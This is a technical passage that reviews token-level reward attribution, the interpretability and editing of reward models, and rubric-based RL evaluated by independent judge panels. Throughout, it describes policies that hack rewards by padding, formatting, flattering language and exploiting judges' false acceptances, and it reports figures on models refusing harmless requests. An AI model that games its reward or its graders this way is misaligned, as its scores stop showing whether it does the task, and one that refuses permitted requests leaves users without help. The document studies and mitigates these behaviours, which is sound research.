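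The method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, called P2T, defines a token's influence as the drop in score when a padding token replaces it. If masking a word in "I like apples" has the same effect as padding, the influences are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. They total 2.4 for a score of 2.1, because removing words one at a time counts some of their joint contribution twice. To avoid running the reward model once per token, P2T estimates all the influences from a single backward pass:

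$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The vectors $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ represent the token and the padding token inside the network. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}R$ measures how the score responds to tiny changes in $e_i$, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from $e_i$ to $e_\varnothing$.

### Why redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose training computes new attributions for every response, and they always satisfy

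$$r(x,y) = \phi_0(x) + \sum_i \phi_i(x,y).$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, calls this property "local accuracy". The baseline $\phi_0$ is the score with every piece removed. If each piece earns its attribution, the whole response earns $r - \phi_0$, and the average over the responses of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i \phi_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \phi_0.$$

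The baseline is the same for every policy, so two policies differ in average reward by the same amount whether the reward is the original score or the summed token attributions. The same policy is therefore best under both. This remains true with the usual KL penalty, which subtracts the same amount in both cases. Cao and colleagues prove the result this way, with a baseline of zero.

The proof doesn't require accurate attributions. A random division of the score would also preserve the best policy, provided the parts added up to the original score. *RUDDER* (2018), an earlier method for moving delayed rewards closer to the actions that earned them, has a similar guarantee for divisions that are not optimal. Dividing the score also leaves every flaw of the reward model in place. In the effort-budget example, the answer with 12 units of coverage and no correctness would still earn 12 points.

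The result holds under three conditions. First, later rewards must not be discounted, although they are in many reinforcement learning problems. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a phrase worth one point contributes 0.90 at token 10 and 0.13 at token 200, so the policy could increase its total reward by moving the phrase earlier. Koo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both train without discounting. Second, the baseline must be the same for every response to a prompt. If 500 blanks scored lower than 50 blanks, a long answer would receive a higher total reward than a short one with the same score. Third, the reward must include the full sum of the attributions, including the negative ones.

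Multiplying the total reward by a constant can affect training. Chan and colleagues first define their reward as the attention-based token rewards plus the original score $r$, which gives every response a total of $2r$. Doubling the score preserves the ranking of responses but has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. They usually take a weighted average of the two instead, which keeps the total at $r$.

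### When the total is right and the shares are wrong

Koo and colleagues prove their version of the result for raw attributions, but in training they first pass the attributions through a softmax, so each token receives the share $e^{\phi_i}/\sum_j e^{\phi_j}$ of the score. The shares add up to 1, so the token rewards sum to the correct total even for LIME, but the signs of the attributions are lost. If a response scores −2 because one phrase contributed +1 and another −3, the helpful phrase gets 98 per cent of the penalty, or −1.96, and the harmful one gets −0.04. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the immediate rewards push training in the wrong direction.

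The training algorithm creates a less obvious problem. Koo, Chan, Cao and their colleagues all use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which evaluates each token by the rewards from that point onward. It excludes earlier rewards because a later choice ordinarily cannot change them. But when the rewards are attributions calculated on the finished response, a later word may change an earlier word's share, and PPO does not count that effect when it evaluates the later word.

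Suppose the first word of a two-word response is fixed and scores 1 on its own. The policy chooses between B and C for the second word.

| Second word | Its score alone | Full score | First word's Shapley value | Second word's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

C gives the better response, but much of the credit for choosing it goes to the first word. PPO counts only the 1.5 for B or the 0.6 for C, so it favours B. In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues distribute 80 per cent of the score through Shapley values and give the rest at the end. With that mixture, B still leads by 1.6 to 0.92. The theorem correctly identifies the best policy, but PPO can converge to a different one.

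A 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell avoids this problem by restricting what the extra reward can depend on. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward preserves the optimal policies. The potential $\Phi$ is a function of the current state (for a language model, the text so far), and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the intermediate potentials cancel over an episode of $T$ steps, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. For texts of finite length, Jenner and Gleave add that the final potential must be zero.

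The reward model's score for the unfinished text would be a valid potential. If the policy still received the original score at the end, the reward for the second word would be $2 - 1 = 1$ for B and $2.2 - 1 = 1.2$ for C, and PPO would choose correctly. Chan and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem for their attention-based rewards, but their potential contains the score of the finished response, which the text so far doesn't determine when the policy samples its words at random.

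### Payments that change the total

Now suppose a developer pays only the positive attributions, perhaps because they look like a list of what the reward model wants. The policy adds two phrases to an answer, one with an attribution of +1 and the other −3, and the other attributions stay as they were. The reward model's score falls by 2, but the policy's pay rises by 1. In general,

$$\sum_i \max(\phi_i, 0) = r - \phi_0 + \sum_i \max(-\phi_i, 0),$$

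so the policy gets the score plus a refund of every penalty. In the fever answer, a warning sign could earn a point while the advice to wait two days cost nothing. This flaw would exist even if the reward model measured quality perfectly.

Rewarding only the few largest attributions has a similar effect. Suppose the baseline is zero and the reward is the sum of the top three attributions. An answer with four phrases worth 4 points each scores 16 and gets a reward of 12. An answer with three phrases worth 5 each and ten mistakes worth −2 each scores −5 but gets a reward of 15.

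A developer might also summarise the attributions of older responses and turn the summary into a fixed reward. Suppose early answers usually contained one warning sign, with an average attribution of 2 points, and training now gives 2 points for every warning sign. An answer with ten signs would receive 20 points. If the reward model counts only the first three, the ten signs actually contribute 6 points, and new Shapley values would give each sign 0.6. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy cannot gain more from a potential-based reward by repeatedly returning to the same states. A fixed reward per mention lacks this protection against repetition.

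P2T departs from the full sum in another way. Its step scores come from a process reward model, and in a step with score $R_s$ each token receives

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\, R_s,$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. A step of $n$ tokens therefore receives $(n + \eta)R_s$ in total. At $R_s = 1$, that is 10.5 for ten tokens and 20.5 for twenty. Whether this encourages long steps depends on how the algorithm averages over tokens. The absolute values also remove the signs. In a step that scores 1, tokens with influences of 2, 1 and −3 receive 1.17, 1.08 and 1.25, so the harmful token gets the most. P2T adds these payments to the usual GRPO advantage, and each token's update uses its own payment. The theorem about total reward doesn't cover such a method.

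*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) keeps each response's total credit fixed by using token weights that average to 1. If $q_t$ is a token's relevance to a particular reward and $\bar{q}$ is the response's average relevance, the token's weight is $(1-\beta) + \beta q_t/\bar{q}$. A token of average relevance has a weight of 1, and no weight falls below $1-\beta$.

Two experiments with step rewards show what can happen when added rewards change the total reward. Both scored each step separately rather than attributing a final score to the steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a process reward model gave "thinking" steps much higher scores than others. When training maximised the sum of the step scores, the policy produced more thinking steps and fewer steps that attempted a solution. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing model with rewards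 for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting, alongside a reward for the result. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the reward for the result fell. The model ran out of its allotted turns in 44.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent when training rewarded only the result.

### What the trials measured

The table compares attribution-based training with training the same model on the same task without token rewards. For Koo and colleagues, it shows their plain SHAP version. Reward scales differ between experiments, so scores are comparable only within a row.

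| Study | Policy and task | Score from the training reward model | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-2, positive film reviews | 7.21 → 8.32 | none |
| | GPT-J 6B, summaries | 9.03 → 9.18 | none |
| | OpenLLaMA 7B, dialogue | 5.78 → 6.55 | AI judge preferred it in 69.3% of pairs |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, positive film reviews | 6.86 → 9.27 | none |
| | Pythia 1B, summaries | 1.60 → 4.35 | Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it in 61.2% |
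| | OpenLLaMA 7B, dialogue | 6.93 → 7.31 | GPT-4 Turbo preferred it in 56.3% |
| Koo and colleagues | OpenLLaMA 7B, dialogue | 5.94 → 5.91 | wins against the starting model, judged by GPT-4 Turbo: 48.7% → 54.0% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback dialogue | 4.35 → 4.46 | same measure: 57.6% → 53.8% |
| *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | not applicable | correct answers: 48.0% → 53.8% |

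A higher score from the training reward model shows only that training maximised that model more effectively. Redistribution doesn't change the best attainable score, so the gains mean that ordinary training had not reached it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better optimisation might worsen over-fitting to a flawed reward model. They saw no sign of this, but say they didn't explore the question fully. Cao and colleagues argue that their gains on film reviews are genuine because the policy earned more reward at the same KL divergence. But low divergence only means that the text is still likely under the starting model, which doesn't guarantee that the reviews are better.

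Some of the gain may also have little to do with attribution. When Chan and colleagues divided the score evenly among all tokens, the dialogue reward rose from 5.78 to 6.44, most of the way to the 6.55 they got with attention. But in Cao and colleagues' dialogue experiment, an even division lowered the final reward from 6.93 to 6.17. In their summarisation task it made almost no difference (1.68 against 1.60), so the jump to 4.35 there presumably depended on which tokens got the credit.

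Preferences from a separate judge are better evidence of quality. Cao and colleagues used about 1,000 responses for each comparison, so the sampling error is roughly 1.6 percentage points and even the 56.3 per cent is clearly above chance. An AI judge may still share some of the reward model's biases, such as favouring a confident tone. Most of these comparisons are also between two trained policies, so they don't show whether either is better than the model before training.

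Koo and colleagues compared their trained models with the starting model. Ordinary training on the first dialogue dataset raised the reward from 5.40 to 5.94, yet GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers only 48.7 per cent of the time. They suspect over-fitting to the reward model, although the figure was 56.3 per cent on the benchmark's helpfulness questions alone. The evidence for their claim that explanation-based rewards avoid over-fitting is mixed. Training with SHAP on that dataset produced almost the same reward and a better win rate, which supports the claim. On UltraFeedback, however, SHAP raised the reward and lowered the win rate by 3.8 points, though it scored higher on MT-Bench, another benchmark with the same judge, by 7.81 to 7.17.

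Koo and colleagues also searched for the best mixture of SHAP, LIME, attention and the original score. The search ran 25 short trials and chose the weights that the same reward model scored highest on validation data, so it too could favour that model's flaws. Combining SHAP and LIME gave the highest reward on both datasets, with win rates of 56.3 and 64.8 per cent. Adding attention reduced the first dataset's reward to 5.74 and its win rate to 51.0 per cent. A perfect search could have given attention zero weight, so they attribute the drop to having too few trials.

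The mathematics results are the clearest evidence of better quality, because a correct answer doesn't depend on a judge's taste. They cover seven benchmarks, with eight sampled solutions per problem. Rewarding only correct final answers gave an average accuracy of 48.0 per cent. Adding the step scores raised this to 50.6, and dividing those scores among tokens according to their influence raised it to 53.8. Accuracy improved in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark tested. But the gain depended heavily on the process reward model, and the weakest of three reduced the average to 50.0. Keeping the signs of the influences should have placed credit more accurately, but it gave 52.6, less than ignoring the signs did.

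P2T kept the reward for correct final answers throughout training, so it never trained on attributions alone. That reward may have limited any hacking of the step scores, but the video-editing model also had a reward for the result, and its results still got worse.

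## Studies of the reward model itself: whether explanations are accurate and whether editing features helps

Attributions can add up to the correct score without being accurate. A better test is to change the response or the inside of the reward model and check whether the score moves as the explanation predicts. Several groups have edited reward models so that a feature linked to reward hacking adds less to the score. The edits usually help the reward model rank fixed pairs of responses, but most of these groups didn't train a policy against the edited reward.

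### What each part of the network contributes

A reward model's last step is a plain weighted sum. The network's internal state at the final token is a vector $h$, and the reward head multiplies it by a fixed vector of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$. The state is itself a running total. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the total, so multiplying every addition by $w$ splits the score into parts:

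$$r = b + w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the additions from layer $\ell$'s attention block and MLP. A model with 32 layers has 64 such additions. The formula leaves out a final rescaling that depends on the overall size of the state, so it is exact for a given response only if that rescaling stays fixed.

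Each part is a component's direct contribution. Changing that component's output might change the score by a different amount, because later components depend on earlier ones. Swapping activations tests this. The experimenter runs the reward model on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output on the rejected response, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in score. Suppose component A directly contributes 2 points to both responses. Swapping its output leaves the score unchanged. Suppose component B directly contributes nothing, but a later component uses B's output to add 3 points to the preferred response only. Swapping B's output then lowers the score by 3 points.

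*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint from April 2026, compares the two measures on Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Nadaf calculated contributions for about 695 preference pairs per model. In each of three categories, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs. Swapping all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for calculating the contributions, and Nadaf did it for only three pairs per model. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its swap effect. A value of 1 means that both measures rank the components in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

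| Pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed the most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points). But swapping had the largest effects in the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09), and almost no effect in the late MLPs.

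Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy: parallel parts of the network compensate for a change in a late component. Redundancy is unlikely to explain the mismatch for the last MLP, because no later component could compensate. That MLP may instead add about the same amount to both responses, as component A does. The large effects of the early layers are also hard to interpret. Swapping an early component over the whole text gives every later layer a mixture of two responses, which could change the score a lot regardless of what the reward model rewards.

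The preprint is still a good reason not to treat a direct contribution as a cause, but its evidence is limited. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often the two measures disagree, and Nadaf treats the individual figures only as point estimates. The contributions for ArmoRM may be approximate, because its score mixes 19 objectives in proportions that depend on the prompt, while the library uses their plain average by default. The comparison also concerns parts of a network, whereas most explanations name words or attributes of a response.

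In another experiment, Nadaf derived an internal direction for each of six named attributes by contrasting responses, then added each direction to Skywork-Reward's internal state. All six raised the score, including confidence (by 0.77 points per unit) and its near opposite, hedging (by 0.71). The directions probably share some broader property that the labels don't capture. When Nadaf compared actual texts, Skywork-Reward scored the more confident versions lower, although that test had only two pairs.

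### Testing explanations that name features

Zhang and colleagues designed their sparse-feature reward model so that a feature's contribution to the score equals the effect of removing it. They first train the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text. They then attach its encoder to the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard the later layers and put the reward weights directly on the features. Training on about 80,000 preference pairs adjusts the reward weights and the earlier layers while the encoder stays fixed. Since the score is just the weighted sum of the features, setting feature $i$ to zero changes it by exactly $z_i w_i$.

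A developer can also change one feature's weight and affect only the responses in which that feature is active. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of a group of safety features, scores shifted on the target dataset and barely changed on the original one. Editing the text is less precise. Deleting a calculation from an answer changes many features at once, and because only a fixed number can be active, another feature may replace the one that disappeared.

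*SEAL* (2024) does not change the reward model. It labels responses for features that developers want and features they don't, then fits a regression that predicts the reward model's scores from the labels. A large coefficient means that responses with the feature tend to score higher than responses that lack it but have the same other labels. The regression is a good way to survey a whole dataset, but it measures only association. If answers with warnings also tend to be more accurate and nobody labelled accuracy, the coefficient for warnings will include some of accuracy's effect on the score.

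RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues published in September 2026, tests explanations by changing the text itself. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's descriptions, then proposes several explanations for each pair of responses. For each explanation, another model adds the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring response and removes that behaviour from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Further training makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations that passed and less likely to produce those that failed.

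He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows the percentage that passed for one reward model, FsfairX, where the trained explainer did best.

| Source of the explanations | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with preset attributes | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 |
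| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

If each rewrite raised or lowered the score at random, about 25 per cent of explanations would pass both tests. The trained explainer does much better, but more than half of its explanations still fail. Some may fail because the rewrite changed something other than the named behaviour. Such changes can also produce false passes, because adding a behaviour usually adds words and the reward model may be responding to length. A pass also shows the direction of an effect, not its size, so the named behaviour could account for only a small part of the original difference.

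This is still the most relevant test for anyone who plans to train a policy, because a policy can earn reward only by changing its text. But it can't show whether a behaviour is good. For the reward model RM-Mistral, the explainer found a preference for breaking a process into ordered steps, which often helps, and one for friendly, validating language, which may encourage flattery. He and colleagues filtered the explanations for likely biases, partly with another language model, and ended up with six, including padding, polished wording and unwarranted decisiveness. Their example of unwarranted decisiveness changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

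They then used the six biases to retrain three reward models. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response in each training pair to include one of the biases, so the reward model learned to prefer the better answer even when the worse one showed the bias. On a benchmark of sound and subtly flawed answers, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, so the explanations account for only about 3 of the 7.6 points. They account for 2.5 of 8.5 points for RM-Mistral and 0.4 of 1.0 for a small Skywork model.

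### Taking out length and formatting

Length was an early target for this kind of correction. People often prefer the longer of two answers because it contains more, and a reward model fitted to their choices can learn to reward length itself. *ODIN* (2024) gave a reward model two heads that use the same internal state. Training pushed one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. *ODIN* then discarded the length head and trained policies on the other one. At a given length, these policies scored higher with a separate evaluator than policies trained on the ordinary reward.

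Removing the overall correlation between reward and length doesn't remove every incentive to write long answers. A reward that favours long answers to open questions and short answers to factual ones could be uncorrelated with length overall, and a policy could still gain by padding its answers to open questions. ODIN also needs a property that is easy to measure, and developers have to train the reward model with both heads.

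Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, edit an existing reward model without retraining it. They target Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and then removed the markup without changing the words. The researchers ran both versions through the reward model and turned the reward model's activations into features, using ready-made sparse autoencoders trained on the underlying language model. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on the Markdown version and how consistent that difference was, and kept the top ten from the first ten layers. When the reward model scores a response, the method sets those ten features to zero, rebuilds the activations from the rest and lets the network continue.

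The names of such features can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini described one selected feature as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but the passages that activated it most strongly show that it responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses and varies their formatting. They also tried a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between the Markdown and plain activations. The table shows the six models' average accuracy in per cent.

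| Reward model | Correct response has better formatting | Same formatting | Incorrect response has better formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

The simpler edit made several of the models favour plain text and reduced accuracy with identical formatting almost to chance. Setting ten features to zero was much safer but removed only part of the bias. The gap between the first and last columns shrank from 42 points to 30, so good formatting still gives a considerable advantage, and training a policy on the edited score would still encourage that formatting.

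The edit may also remove useful information. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in Skywork-Reward and set them to zero in another model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on pairs with identical formatting fell from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent. They suggest that Tulu uses some of these features to judge clarity or structure. They evaluated the edit on fixed pairs, not on a policy trained with the edited reward.

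### Editing the weights of the reward head

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) target flaws that are harder to define than formatting. They also built RewardHackBench, the benchmark of 1,203 pairs that He and colleagues used. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing step of reasoning or the removal of a necessary caveat, without changing its length or structure much. The flawed answers average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so length can't explain the results. The remaining pairs come from an existing general benchmark.

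Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of test pairs, but these averages include some severe failures. GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time when the other answer had its caveats removed.

To correct a reward model, Liu and colleagues choose the three or four professional categories where it does worst. Within each, they take the training pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer and average the difference between the two internal states, flawed minus good. These averages are the directions to remove. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the space they span, the new weights are

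$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

The rest of the network stays the same. Suppose the internal state has two numbers, the weights are $w = (4, 3)$, and the flawed answers differ from the good ones by $(2, 0)$ on average. The flaw then adds 8 points to the reward. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights become $(0, 3)$ and the flaw adds nothing. With $\alpha = 1.25$, they become $(-1, 3)$ and the flaw lowers the reward by 2 points.

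Liu and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 2.50, so all eight edited models penalise the directions they used to reward. If a direction came from answers that had lost their caveats, for example, a policy trained on the edited score might gain by adding unnecessary ones. The edit also affects good answers that share the direction. In the example, an improvement that shifts the state by $(1, 1)$ originally earned 7 points. It earns 2 with $\alpha = 1.25$ and loses 3 with $\alpha = 2.5$.

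On new pairs from the targeted categories, average accuracy rose from 62.3 to 86.2 per cent. The better of two fine-tuned versions of each model, trained on a mixture of the same pairs and general preference data, averaged about 17 points lower. These averages come from the detailed results; Liu and colleagues state a smaller gain of 21.1 points in their text. They also write that all eight models improved on the other categories, but their detailed results show that three got worse, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

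Average accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, rose by about 5 points. Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench results into account when choosing $\alpha$, so this isn't a fully independent check. Accuracy could also fall in individual subjects. GRM-Llama-3.2's accuracy rose from 32 to 64 per cent on chat but fell from 36 to 29 per cent on mathematics.

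Part of each direction was general writing style, so Liu and colleagues tried removing the style part and the rest separately. Removing only style lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, and removing only the rest raised it by 5.3 points. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points. An explanation that covered only one part would therefore be a poor guide to what to edit. They did not study what happens when a policy trains on the edited reward.

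### Averaging a feature out of the score

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, describe a process reward model that gave a high score of 0.973 to a step in a mathematical solution that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They suspect that such models respond partly to features like stock phrases or step length because the people or programs that labelled the training data favoured steps with those features.

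They train a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the reward model, using 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps in total. They treat a feature as suspect if its average activity on steps that are wrong but score highly differs from its average on all other steps by more than four standard errors. To score a new step, they replace the suspect feature's value with each of a range of typical values, rerun the rest of the reward model each time, and average the results, weighting each score by how common the value is.

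Suppose a feature is either on or off, 30 per cent of all steps have it, and a given step would score 0.9 with it on and 0.5 with it off. The adjusted score is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62$ whether or not that step has the feature, so a policy gains nothing by switching it on.

This average removes the bias only if the feature affects the labels without being part of correct reasoning. The selection test can't establish that, because the two groups differ in correctness as well as in score. A feature's activation could differ between them because the feature helps the reward model detect errors. The test also accepts features that are less active on the wrong steps, and some of those could be signs of sound reasoning.

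Song and colleagues do have evidence that the suspect features matter. Adjusting them lowered the scores of wrong, high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and left the scores of other steps nearly unchanged, while adjusting random features did almost nothing. They also tested the adjusted scores in a search for solutions, where a language model proposed next steps for each problem and the search kept the partial solutions with the highest scores. Averaged over two reward models and three language models, the share of correct final answers rose from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on the easier GSM8K.

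Correct answers are better evidence of quality than accuracy on fixed pairs. Searching also tests the reward model to some extent, because the search is likely to keep a wrong step with an inflated score. But the language model doesn't change, so it proposes the same kinds of steps and can't learn to produce whatever the adjusted score still overrates.

### Training a policy on the edited reward

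An edit can completely remove a feature from the reward and still leave the policy with another shortcut. Suppose the reward in the effort-budget example also counts confident tone, $t$, so that $R = c + d + t$. A point of correctness still takes 3 of the 12 units of effort and a point of coverage takes 1, while a point of tone takes 2. Training on this reward puts all the effort into coverage. An edit then removes coverage, leaving $R = c + t$. The edited reward correctly ranks every pair of answers that differ only in correctness and coverage, so it would get a perfect score on a benchmark of such pairs. But each unit of effort adds half a point of reward if spent on tone and a third of a point if spent on correctness. Training on the edited reward therefore puts all the effort into tone, which produces 6 points of tone, no correctness and a quality of zero.

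Policy training is therefore part of the test. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a policy that already exploits its reward and retrain it on a corrected one. They don't need the original reward model. Instead, they estimate what it rewarded by comparing the policy with the version from before reinforcement learning. A new network receives one response from the trained policy and four from the earlier version, and learns to give the first the highest score. Its loss uses the probability

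$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}},$$

where $R_i$ is the score of response $i$. If the trained policy's response scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network gives it a probability of 65 per cent.

The new network learns what changed during training, which may not be what the original reward model rewarded. A habit that spread along with rewarded behaviour would also get a high score. Beigi and colleagues therefore tested the method on five policies whose reward models they knew. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the originals' in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons.

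The next step splits the reconstructed reward into sparse features. Beigi and colleagues collect about 100 to 500 responses that they know to be hacked. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on these responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a policy with a length bias, this flagged 22 features, which they grouped as needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. They can then retrain the policy on the reward without these features, or subtract the flagged part so that hacking lowers the reward. Both corrections use a KL penalty.

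The table compares these two corrections with earlier remedies. InfoRM restricts how much information the reward model can use. The first two columns come from a controlled experiment in which a reference reward model stands in for true quality. The third comes from the experiment on length bias, and the last comes from one on excessive caution.

| Policy trained with | Reference reward | Proxy minus reference | Wins at equal length | Refusals of harmless requests |
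|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | not given | 14.5% |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |

The proxy reward, which is the sum of the first two columns, fell from 5.38 to 4.79 when the training penalised the flagged features, while the reference reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. The lost proxy reward did not reflect quality, at least as the reference model measures it. The policy also became no less cautious with harmful requests, refusing 91.2 per cent of them, compared with 89.8 per cent before.

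These results show that removing flagged features can improve a policy as well as a reward model's rankings. But the reference reward is also a model and could make the same errors as the proxy. The KL penalty also limited how far the policy could move toward other shortcuts, so longer training might give different results. The method also needs examples of the hacking in advance, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge makes it less useful against unanticipated behaviour. In the effort-budget example, the answers that exploit coverage would not reveal the problem with tone. A developer would have to retrain the policy, notice the new behaviour and collect examples of it before the method could find that feature too.

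## Rubric training checked by independent judges

Testing a reward by training a policy on it requires a grader that had no part in the training. Several recent experiments on rubric rewards use stronger AI judges as the grader. The design comes from earlier research on ordinary reward models.

### A second scorer that training never sees

Tracking quality with human graders is expensive, because every point on a training curve needs many comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response it scored higher was always marked as the preferred one. The researchers used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised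 policies against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first coefficient, $\alpha$, sets the early gains, and the second, $\beta$, sets how quickly they shrink. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20, and the gain is gone by a divergence of 148. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1, at a divergence of 106. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could train against them for longer before the gold score fell. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)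 cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Because the gold model produced the labels, the experiment could measure only the gap between the proxy and those labels. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which their setup doesn't capture. Rubric training has both gaps, because the judge can misapply the rubric and the rubric can leave out part of what makes an answer good.

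### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two gaps separately. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on prompts from RubricHub, a collection of questions with machine-written rubrics. They used 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts for training and held others back for testing.

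The researchers trained the model twice in each domain, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept the other settings the same. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but did not influence the training. Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts on the starting model's answers with the panel's majority vote. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

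| Training judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly marks as met | Wrongly marks as not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Strong | Medical | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Both judges wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes this as the usual pattern. In training, a wrong rejection withholds reward from good content, while a wrong acceptance rewards the policy for content that isn't there.

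The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge accepts, as in the fever example. None of the criteria in these datasets has a negative weight.

### Counting the credits that the panel rejects

A rising reward can reflect better answers, growing exploitation of the judge's errors, or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had only just begun to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

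$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise.

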